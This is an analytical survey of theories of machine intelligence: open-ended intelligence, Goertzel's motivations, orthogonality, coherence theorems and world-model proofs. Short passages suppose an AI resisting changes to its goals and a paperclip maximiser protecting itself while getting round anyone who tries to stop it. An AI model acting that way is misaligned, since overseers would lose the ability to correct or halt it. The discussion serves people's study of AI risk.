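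The child remains recognisably herself from one week to the next, but may be very different after twenty years. Weinbaum and Veitas call this a fluid identity. They borrow the term sense-making from the enactive school of cognitive science, but reject that school's view that all value comes from preserving one's identity. Breaking up an old structure can also be part of intelligence, as when scientists give up a theory for a better one.

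Goertzel also uses the example of childhood. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review article that shares its title with a book by Nick Bostrom, he says that a developing mind not only gains knowledge and skill but also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. An AI that kept maximising its original goals whatever happened would never develop in this sense. But he also explains that parts of a child's DNA become active when she reaches certain stages and has certain experiences. Evolution has therefore partly determined her development in advance. Childhood shows that goals can change greatly within one life, but it doesn't show that they can arise without any earlier standard.

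### A measure without goals

Weinbaum and Veitas sketch a way to measure open-ended intelligence in a population of interacting agents, without referring to any goal:

Int(P) = F(I(P), OC(P))

I(P) is integration, the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole population P. It grows as the agents' states become more closely linked. OC(P) is operational complexity, which is based on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is the sum, over every group size up to half the population, of the average mutual information between a group of that size and the rest of the population. Weinbaum and Veitas don't specify the function F beyond saying that it should balance the two quantities.

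Four switches, each of which is on half the time, are enough to try the formulas out.

| Arrangement | Possible states of the whole | Integration | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four independent | 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two matched pairs | 4 | 2 bits | 2.33 bits |
| All four always alike | 2 | 3 bits | 2 bits |

In the middle row, each single switch shares 1 bit with the other three. A group of two shares nothing with the other two if it is a matched pair, and 2 bits if it takes one switch from each pair. The average over all groups of two is 1.33 bits. Adding the 1 bit for single switches gives a total of 2.33 bits.

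The two matched pairs of switches have the highest complexity, which fits the aim of giving high scores to systems that are neither chaotic nor uniform, but they are not intelligent. Weinbaum and Veitas also write that independent agents have the highest operational complexity, because the whole can then be in the most states, yet their formula gives such agents zero. They accept that their formulas ignore what signals mean to the agents exchanging them, and they are unsure whether anyone can measure individuation in general. They also attribute a limited intelligence to rivers, galaxies and buildings, so the theory does little to distinguish minds from other things that hold together.

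Mutual information equals the average improvement in a forecaster's base-2 log score when she sees one part of a system before forecasting another. The only numbers in the theory therefore measure how well the parts of a system predict one another. Weinbaum and Veitas measure intelligence without reward, but their measure still depends on prediction.

### Goertzel's version

Goertzel turned these ideas into a theory of motivation in *Open-Ended Motivations*, which dates from about 13 August 2021. He announced "a couple" of blog posts he had just published in a message that day headed *AGI discussion group, Aug 13 7:30AM Pacific*. They included *Paraconsistent Interzones*, which *Open-Ended Motivations* describes as the post immediately before it.

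He defines intelligence as a system's ability to maintain itself as an individual and to transform itself into something beyond its present reality, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources. He considers this closest to Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, but his definition also requires fundamental change. He says a computable version of AIXI might maximise reward very well and still be poor at both maintaining and transforming itself.

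The two halves of the definition can conflict. A system may lose the chance to become something new by staying stable, or fail to survive a radical change. They can also help each other, because a strong individual is often better able to change. When a caterpillar becomes a moth, one can say both that it has survived and that it is gone. Goertzel holds that for anyone who is really growing, "Future me is the same as past me" is both true and false.

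In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Goertzel therefore uses paraconsistent logic, which prevents this, so that a mind can hold a contradiction about itself without having to accept every other statement. *Paraconsistent Interzones* describes spaces that permit "limited forms of paradox and inconsistency" and connect more strictly consistent spaces.

Goertzel also gives a rough formal version. An observer watches a chain of systems, each of which she recognises as a continuation of the last. She judges the chain's intelligence by the complexity of its environment and of its interactions with it. Her judgement depends on what she considers complex and on what she accepts as the same system continuing, much as Legg and Hutter's scores depend on the reference machine. Some observers might rank lines of bacteria above any person, because they have survived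 and changed for billions of years in complex environments. Goertzel says that open-ended intelligence, by its nature, cannot be fully captured by any particular formalisation, and he offers his own only as a partial help. His position is consistent, but it gives no way to check whether one system has more open-ended intelligence than another.

### Evidence that does not cancel out

Goertzel calls expected reward closed-ended "in a quite extreme and remarkable sense", because good and bad results cancel out in a single number. He suggests that a mind should keep promising and unpromising scenarios separate, since it may learn from both.

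Suppose a drug improves half of patients' health by 10 points and reduces the other half's by 10, so its average effect is zero. A doctor who looked only at the average would see no difference between the drug and a sugar pill, but one who knew about both groups might look for what distinguishes them and find a blood test that does so perfectly. She could then replace the action "give the drug" with "give the drug to patients with this result", for an average gain of 5 points across all patients.

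A good reward-maximiser can also keep separate hypotheses. AIXI averages its hypotheses only to choose an action, and it explores when the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it. Goertzel's criticism therefore applies to systems that store only averages. Any doctor must eventually decide whether to give the drug, however many scenarios she keeps in mind.

Goertzel also suggests that thinking about the scenarios may change what counts as a reward, which is harder for a reward-maximiser to accommodate. If the health score measures only blood pressure, and patients whose score improves complain that they can no longer get out of bed, the doctor should question the score itself. In OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AI project, the system can reason about its reward function and revise it. AIXI can't do this because its task is to maximise whatever reward it receives.

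Goertzel still gives prediction and reward a place in how an advanced mind works, and mainly denies that they are its ultimate purpose. He keeps expected reward as a "cognitive tool" and says that predictive models often help a system both to survive and to transform itself. His 2015 review also keeps achieving complex goals in complex environments as a working definition of intelligence for building AI, though he doubts that it will seem relevant to his "AGI descendants" a thousand years from now.

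### Survival and growth as aims

A critic can reply that the theory has only replaced one aim with another. Goertzel describes the motivation of an open-ended intelligence as two goals. The first is to maintain its individuation and transcend itself, and the second is to enable all systems to do the same. This departs somewhat from Weinbaum and Veitas, who wanted to describe intelligence before any goals exist and denied that it must favour the survival of any identity.

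Goertzel answers that nobody can know beforehand what success at G0 would look like. An observer can often identify in hindsight a goal that the system was implicitly pursuing, but the goals it will have after a deep transformation are generally impossible to foresee. This is a good objection to fixing a reward function at the start, but G0 can still be an aim. A mother can hope that her daughter will surpass her in ways she cannot imagine, and later be glad or disappointed.

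In *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, Thomas Ringstrom suggests a way to give such a mind a precise objective. Ringstrom agrees that maximising reward is not enough for open-ended agents, and proposes that they generate goals by seeking empowerment, roughly the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Empowerment needs no outside reward, but it is still a quantity to maximise. The proposal therefore answers the complaint that open-endedness has no score by bringing back much of what Goertzel wanted to leave behind.

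Goertzel does not always give survival the same importance. In the 2015 review he imagines a contest between two AIs, one free to build any successor and the other limited to successors that continue its identity or goals. He expects the first to win because it has more designs to choose from. Its successors would also have to keep building powerful successors, or the line would drop out of the contest. Competition might therefore weaken attachment to a particular self while preserving something that works like an aim.

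### Paperclips

The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, is the best-known example of a powerful mind with a foolish goal. It illustrates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a mind is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate goal might be.

Goertzel says that no open-ended intelligence would try to maximise paperclips, because success would mean destroying itself without becoming anything greater. He accepts that a paperclip maximiser may be possible, but would call it a "rogue physical process", like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence.

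However, the machine would have to destroy itself only at the very end. Until then it would have every reason to protect itself, and to rebuild itself into more powerful forms in order to make more paperclips. An observer might find it excellent at both halves of Goertzel's definition for millions of years. Goertzel could answer that a mind whose highest goal never changes has not really transformed itself. That would exclude the machine from his definition, but it would be no less dangerous, because it would still have the same factories and the same skill at getting round anyone who tried to stop it.

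Goertzel's more substantial reply concerns probability. In the 2015 review, he points out that a person's head could in principle reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. He argues that what matters is which goals are likely to accompany which minds in practice. People will build an AI, teach it and work with it rather than pick it at random from all possible minds, and its goals will develop together with its abilities. Weinbaum likewise told him that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel presented two theses of his own as more solid than Bostrom's, though he described them as "far from definitively proven".

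This makes the paperclip machine less likely than we would estimate by counting possible minds, but nobody has established how much less. The chicken example is a poor guide because physicists can calculate that such an event is extremely improbable, and no comparable calculation exists for the goals of future AIs.

On 1 October 2025 Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a post on his blog, *Eurykosmotron*, titled *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He accuses them of treating intelligence as pure optimisation, cut off from the experience and relationships that shape real minds. He accepts that a superintelligence could in theory combine a very narrow goal with a very broad understanding of the world, but sees "no rational reason to assume it's likely".

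His evidence is that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, that people extend compassion more widely than most other mammals, and that training can influence the values of language models. But mammals also nurse their young, and compassion may come more from parental care than from intelligence. The point about language models can even support the other side, because if developers can give similar models different values by training them differently, then ability alone does not determine a model's values.

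### The debate with Liron Shapira

Goertzel debated his position with one of its critics in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a podcast episode dated 19 May 2026 in Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* listing. Asked about orthogonality, he called it "a very dishonest and misleading idea", but agreed that its weakest form is probably true, meaning that at least one possible AI is extremely intelligent and has repugnant values. He was less sure whether a large share of possible AIs are like this, and thought the important question was whether people would build one.

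He also described trying to settle the matter mathematically. He had found what he considered a reasonably rigorous argument that an AI that starts out compassionate, with the right design, would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. But he had not convinced himself that one that started out nasty would become compassionate, so he cannot derive good values from self-maintenance and self-transformation alone. The first result is also hard to reconcile with his 2015 view that superintelligent AIs would probably leave their explicit goals behind. Perhaps a goal as broad as compassion can last while nearly everything else about a mind changes, but then at least one of the mind's goals would be stable.

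Goertzel said that the tension between maintaining oneself and transcending oneself had existed since the beginning of the universe. He said attempts to build a superintelligence without it would fail because someone would connect the restricted system to something else, and the larger system would grow. Three days later, Shapira said on a livestream that he did not see transcendence as a universal drive. Horseshoe crabs give his view some support. They have kept much the same outward form for hundreds of millions of years, so survival does not always involve radical change.

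During the debate, Shapira proposed that the best agents' power to achieve goals would grow rapidly, as computing power has. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe, and expected even an early superintelligence to regard achieving goals as one of our "very silly notions". Yet he saw no fundamental contradiction between Legg and Hutter's definition and Weinbaum's. He reasoned that a complex system that maintains and transforms itself in a complex world will meet many challenges and achieve many complex goals along the way.

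Shapira then asked whether the measured power of such systems to achieve goals would still rise exponentially, even if that was not their focus. "Sure," said Goertzel. He compared it to his own ability to beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every game on the playground, which does not sum up what he has achieved in life. On this view, a superintelligence would score far above people on a measure of goal achievement, but the score would not capture what mattered most about it. Shapira, however, was worried that people and AIs share one world, where one side's success can prevent the other's. That can happen even if the AI, like Goertzel on the playground, does not care about winning.

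## 2018 to 2025: whether every very capable mind must predict and pursue aims

Several theorems seem to count against Goertzel's view of superintelligence, because they apply at any level of ability and assume little about a mind's design. The older ones concern consistent preferences, which many researchers connect with avoiding waste. Those from 2024 and 2025 connect competence with prediction.

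### The utility theorem and the money pump

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, so a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) lists the theorem's four axioms. The table restates them and gives an example of breaking each.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
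|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other | Having no preference between two careers, and still none after a small pay rise in one of them |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea |
| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, it still does after the same chance of Z replaces part of each | Preferring coffee to tea, but preferring a coin toss between tea and cake to one between coffee and cake |
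| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Wanting an extra dollar, but refusing any risk of death to get it, however small |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, a traveller might prefer the sea to the mountains and the mountains to staying at home. If the sea has a utility of 1 and home has 0, and she is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a 70% chance of the sea (otherwise home), then the mountains have a utility of 0.7. These utilities determine her other choices. For instance, she prefers an 80% chance of the mountains to a 50% chance of the sea, with home as the alternative in both cases, because their expected utilities are 0.56 and 0.5.

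This theorem takes the traveller's probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that also derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences. Anyone who meets Savage's conditions acts as if she had both beliefs and aims.

Neither theorem is about waste. People usually argue that a capable mind would obey the axioms by using money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leave it worse off. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) discusses an example that Yudkowsky had used. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Jose to San Francisco. Starting in San Francisco, it pays $50 to go to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to get back to San Francisco. It is then $150 poorer, and if its preferences stay the same, it will make the same trades again.

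Inconsistent beliefs can cost money too. Suppose a gambler gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and also gives a dry day a 60% chance. To him, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. He buys both for $1.20. Exactly one pays $1, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Yudkowsky concluded that sufficiently strong and general optimisation would remove any waste that people could easily spot. People should therefore not expect to predict any particular inconsistency in the behaviour of a mind far more capable than their own.

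### Accuracy converges, destinations do not

The 2025 version of the argument, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, makes more allowance for imperfect minds. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. They conclude that a mind doing any difficult task very effectively is, in some sense, doing belief-like work and preference-like work, perhaps without knowing it.

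Yudkowsky and Soares expect predictions and aims to develop differently as minds improve. Suppose engineers train several systems to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any system that gets good at this will expect blue, grey or black rather than plaid. If a system makes mistakes, more data and computing power may correct them. Aims have no such common standard, as in the example of Alice's and Bob's pizzas, so they expect general training to make an AI's beliefs more accurate without making its aims better.

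The condition that the minds share the same information matters because minds with different aims will look at different things. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent, for instance, never learns what its second lever does, however well it predicts the first. Two superintelligences might agree about everything both had studied but disagree about many other things.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that prediction itself requires steering. To predict the physical world, a mind may have to invent theories, run experiments, and change its plans if, say, the apparatus needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next serves a purpose. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids such choices because it has unlimited computation and does not select its data, but a finite predictor has to decide how to use its time. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build a superintelligence that only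 predicts, although a predictor's internal choices could all serve the narrow aim of accuracy.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim that an agent without a utility function must risk waste, and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't concern waste. Dutch books do, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns wasteful policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps also concern waste, but they rest on assumptions about how the agent will trade.

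Thornley thinks advanced AIs might not satisfy the completeness axiom. Suppose you are offered a choice between two pots, each containing ten dollar bills. You are indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot would make you prefer it. If the choice is instead between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give you one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Having to choose doesn't remove the gap, because you can choose arbitrarily.

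A gap seems to make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. For example, an agent might own the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The trader then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. If the agent accepts that too, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the egg. He shows that the rule protects the agent from every money pump used to argue for completeness.

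The rule could conflict with the agent's preferences only if the agent had turned down A and later had to choose between B, which is worse than A, and C, which is worse than B. The rule would exclude B and leave C. But C is then also worse than A, so an agent that foresaw both choices would have kept A. The argument assumes that the agent's definite preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. An agent that fails the last two conditions may lose money through ignorance or poor reasoning, and that loss is not evidence against its preferences.

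The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but he assumes completeness when arguing for the other three. In 2023 another philosopher, Adam Bales, also concluded that the argument from avoiding exploitation fails.

These objections defeat the claim that a superintelligence must have a utility function, though they don't show that real ones will have gaps in their preferences. They also offer only limited support for Goertzel's view, because an agent with gaps still has aims, even if those aims don't fit on a single scale. It would always take the egg and the dollar over the egg alone, and might work hard to get either the egg or the album.

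### A utility function for any behaviour

No utility function matches the preferences of an agent with gaps. But an observer who sees only what an agent does can always find a function that fits its behaviour, as Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, explains. If h is the history so far and a is an action, the function is:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

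The agent gets the maximum at every step, and any agent that acts differently gets less. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions.

Suppose a robot twitches left or right three times, which allows eight sequences. For each sequence, a function that gives one point per matching twitch scores that sequence 3 and every other sequence lower. The claim that the robot maximises some utility function is therefore true whatever the robot does. The claim becomes testable if the function must give every left twitch one fixed value and every right twitch a different one. A robot maximising such a function must produce three lefts or three rights, so an observer who sees left, right, left knows that the narrower claim is false.

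Any useful claim about a superintelligence's utility function therefore has to restrict the function somehow. Ngo gives two reasons not to restrict it to the state of the world at each moment, which is the obvious way to make the round trip from San Francisco count as a waste. First, this excludes sensible goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in the final year need not contain any record of whether that happened. Second, it doesn't show that the trip is a waste, because the traveller is older and has new memories when she returns, so she never gets back to exactly the same state. If the function can instead depend on whole histories, the trip still need not be a waste, because she may like round trips.

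People recognise waste in ordinary life because they ignore details like these, but no theorem determines which details an alien mind should ignore. Ngo later lost confidence in his two formal definitions of consistent behaviour, though he still stood by the broad argument. He also accepted, contrary to Goertzel, that a sufficiently intelligent system would be unlikely to change its utility function much. The better a system is at achieving its goals, the more it loses if those goals change.

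Even with sensible restrictions, several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planning method. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose, and the moves fit both explanations.

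Shah uses his result to separate intelligence from the pursuit of goals. He imagines a system with a part that predicts the future very accurately and knows how to bring about different outcomes, but whose actions don't depend on that part at all. He thinks such a system seems intelligent, although nobody would build one. A critic could refuse to call it intelligent, but would then be including goals in the definition of intelligence, as Legg and Hutter did. Shah argues only that we can't infer goals from intelligence alone, and leaves open whether people are likely to build AIs that have goals.

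People might also build superhuman abilities without giving them all to one agent. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a framework in which separate systems would each do a particular kind of work, such as designing a drug or writing software. Ngo notes that these services have limits on the time and resources they use, and that a preference about momentary states of the world can't capture such limits. The collection could be superintelligent by Genewein and colleagues' standard without having one overall aim. Each service would still have a task, and would have to anticipate results to do most tasks well. Drexler's proposal therefore counts more against the idea that a superintelligence must have a unified purpose than against the idea that it needs prediction or narrow aims.

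### Pressure towards consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks Shah overlooks two points. First, a theorem can change which behaviour is likely without making any behaviour impossible, and likelihood is what matters. Second, whether an agent is consistent depends on what it wants as well as what it does.

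She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to drive off once its couple agree where to go.

An AI could be in a similar position. Grace describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by switching to an evenings-only membership. It now pays $6 for less than it originally got for $5. The assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. If it instead wants its user to have both a good membership and money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and more consistent competitors may do better.

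Grace expects such changes to leave an agent close to where it started. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start valuing a peculiar sequence of trades. It will pursue its aims more effectively because it no longer works against itself. Similarly, a company that changes its chief executive every week, each reversing the last one's policies, will get less done than one that keeps any of them.

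She doesn't know how strong this pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made people consistent, and she cites the Allais paradox as an example. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that gives $1 million under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second. Independence therefore requires people to take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

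Grace's argument gives a reason to think that aims are more likely in minds that people design or that have to compete. It is weaker for the solitary, secure minds that Goertzel imagined, and Grace says that it doesn't obviously apply to anything without preferences.

### What adaptable agents must know

The case for prediction rests on a different kind of theorem, which compares an agent with the world it actually lives in. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem showing that some best controller of a system responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. The response could be the same in every state, as with a heater that is always on. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that this is much weaker than the claim people often quote the theorem as proving, that any good controller of a system must have a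 model of it.

Richens and Everitt prove something closer to the popular version of the claim. They show that any agent that keeps doing well after a large set of changes to its environment, without retraining, must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model describes what would happen if someone intervened, as well as what tends to occur together. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain.

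The main example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. She has to judge how ill each patient is, and can't practise by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse. To do this well for every treatment that might come up, she must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do this as well as she does.

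The proof works by finding the points at which an agent changes its decision. In an invented example, a doctor has to guess whether a patient is infected, without examining anyone. A random share of the ward has received a drug, and the experimenters have infected everyone else. She guesses "infected" as long as she thinks more than half the ward is infected. If she changes her answer when the treated share reaches 62.5%, she must think that exactly half the ward is infected at that point. The untreated patients make up 37.5% of the ward, so she must think that infected treated patients make up the other 12.5%. Since 12.5% is a fifth of 62.5%, she expects a 20% infection rate among treated patients. Richens and Everitt combine many such questions to reconstruct the whole causal model.

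Their conditions are demanding. The agent must know which change has occurred. The changes must affect every relevant variable and include random mixtures, as in the ward. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, but the decision must not affect the things that determine success, so the result covers diagnosis and forecasting but not driving a car. The result also excludes a few finely tuned environments. If the agent always makes the best decision, its model is exact. If it falls slightly short, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links.

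Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for any objective in the same environment. Training for one narrow objective under many conditions could therefore produce knowledge with much wider uses.

### How to read a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about agents whose actions change the world. Any such agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals, over many steps, has learned a predictive model of its environment. They had asked whether doing without such a model could be a shortcut to general AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations.

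The theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and picks its actions without randomness. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. These conditions don't require the agent to satisfy the utility theorem's axioms.

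For any action in any state, let P be the true probability that a particular state comes next, and P̂ the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. The error then satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the largest possible error for an event with a true probability of 50%.

| Agent's chance of success, relative to the best possible | Depth of goals | Largest error |
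|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 10 percentage points |
| At least 50% | 101 | 10 percentage points |
| At least 10% | 501 | 10 percentage points |
| 100% | 5,001 | 1 percentage point |

An agent that keeps a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on very long tasks must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a 1% chance, the limit on the model's error for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 2 percentage points. That is twice the event's probability, so the agent may not need to know that the event can happen.

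An observer can extract the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two bets on its own future. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent must press it ten times, returning to the button after each try. The agent can bet that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times, and its choice of action shows which bet it took. With r at 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and "at most 6" has 35%, so a perfect agent picks "more". With r at 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches. From the switch alone, the observer can tell that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the range narrows to about one percentage point. The observer needs to know only what the agent would do for each r, and doesn't have to see the door or the agent's internal workings.

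For agents that look only one step ahead, however, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can use an agent's choices to put any useful limit on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Suppose its only task is to open a door on the next step, and a red button is more likely to work than a blue one. It presses red whether the chances are 60% and 30% or 99% and 1%.

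They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information for a model.

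*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for things as different as video generators, learned simulators and predictors of an action's results. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that each action leads to each next state. They prove that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent plans with it. Block's gigantic table would pass the same test if it listed a good action for every history and goal. Brooks could therefore still be right that engineers don't have to build an explicit model. The theorem shows that the knowledge has to get into the agent somehow, but not that prediction is the mechanism.

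The theorem has no upper limit on ability, so it is unusually relevant to minds far more capable than ours. The guaranteed accuracy of the model improves as an agent reaches deeper goals. Richens and colleagues add that where nobody can learn how a system behaves, no agent can be sure of reaching distant goals in it, and the agent will have to learn as it goes.

### Minds that do not pursue goals

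Both world-model theorems assume an agent that does well at some task, so they can't show that every mind has aims. For example, they imply nothing about Lem's ocean, which has no known standard of success.

The 2025 theorem can apply to a mind that could reach goals but doesn't care about them, because it depends on what an agent would do if it took up each goal, not on whether it values any of them. Goertzel's self-transforming systems might be minds of this kind. If such a mind could reach many distant goals whenever it took them up, and its environment met the theorem's conditions, an observer could derive an accurate world model from its choices.

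The 2024 theorem requires only one objective, pursued through many changes in the world. That objective might be survival, and then even Goertzel's definition of intelligence, which emphasizes maintaining oneself in unpredictable situations, would require prediction. But the theorem applies only to agents that make nearly the best decision after every change, a much higher standard than survival, which even bacteria manage. Self-maintenance also nearly always involves acting on the environment, which the theorem doesn't cover, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended.

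Shah's twitching robot falls outside Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem for another reason. The theorem requires that the best decision vary with the environment, but the robot's score depends only on its twitches. It maximises that score perfectly in every environment without predicting any of them. An agent can therefore have a utility function in the formal sense without predicting anything, and the argument for prediction applies only to agents whose success depends on how the world behaves.

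## 2019 to 2026: explanation, learning efficiency and novelty as alternatives

Ned Block's gigantic lookup table could pass the world-model test and score well on Legg and Hutter's measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently an agent acquires skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they could not prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. By this measure, the lookup table isn't intelligent, because it starts out complete and acquires no skill. Other researchers would replace prediction and reward, the foundations of the older theories, with explanation or the endless production of new things.

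### Skill per unit of information

Chollet's formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

I = Avg{T} ω θ Σ{C} p(C) · G / (P + E)

The average covers every task T in a chosen scope. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it. C is a course of practice after which the learner solves the task, and p(C) is its probability. The other three quantities concern S, the shortest program that solves the task. K(S) is the length of S, and "K(S given x)" is the length of the shortest program that produces S from x.

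| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G, generalisation difficulty | K(S given N and A₀) / K(S) | The share of the solution missing from both the learner's initial state, A₀, and N, the shortest program that does best in practice |
| P, priors | (K(S) − K(S given A₀)) / K(S) | The share that the learner starts with |
| E, experience | Σ{t} (K(S given Aₜ) − K(S given Aₜ and dₜ)) / K(S) | The share that the new data, dₜ, offer the learner at each step t, added up over all steps |

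Suppose S is 100 bits long and a learner starts with 20 of them, so P is 0.2. N supplies another 50, which leaves 30, so G is 0.3. If the learner absorbs each of the 80 bits it lacks the first time it sees them, E is 0.8 and the last part of the formula is 0.3/1 = 0.3. If it has to see each bit twice, E is 1.6 and the result falls to 0.3/1.8, or about 0.17. If the developers build in the whole solution, G and the result are both zero.

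Reward remains in this formula as θ. Each task has a scoring function that gives every response a number, and a system's skill is its average total score. Chollet uses reward only as a measure and does not try to model why a system would pursue a high score.

Chollet disagrees with the theory of prediction about simplicity. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". A very short program labels positive numbers true and negative numbers false. If the next point is −0.1 and is also true, that program fails, while a longer one that stores both points and copies the nearer one's label succeeds. Chollet concludes that a program needs extra length to prepare for the future. Similarly, he says that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible would be badly educated.

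This counts against a learner that keeps only the shortest program, but Solomonoff's predictor keeps the longer ones too. Chollet's formula accounts for information but not computation, though he mentions computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. Solomonoff's data-efficient predictor is therefore a natural candidate for Chollet's ideal learner, which would make prediction the core of learning efficiency.

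The formula also limits how far a superintelligence could exceed an efficient human. A learner that acquires all of S must have got it from its priors, its data or luck. Without luck, P and E add up to at least 1, so G / (P + E) cannot exceed 1. Once a learner reaches that limit, a better mind would have to reach higher skill or learn tasks that others can't.

Chollet designed his measure to compare general AI with people, not to assess minds far beyond human level. He wants its tasks to assume only the knowledge he thinks people are born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. He denies that his definition of intelligence is the "one true" definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's ARC benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles, may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

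Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, treats learning as separate from intelligence. A language model with frozen parameters can no longer learn, but Ng would call it intelligent in any field where it answers every question correctly. Chollet would call the frozen model a product of intelligence. The dialogue in *On a measure of intelligence* accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole notion reduces to it. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a frozen system that outperformed tens of thousands of experts would be a superintelligence, however inefficiently it had learned.

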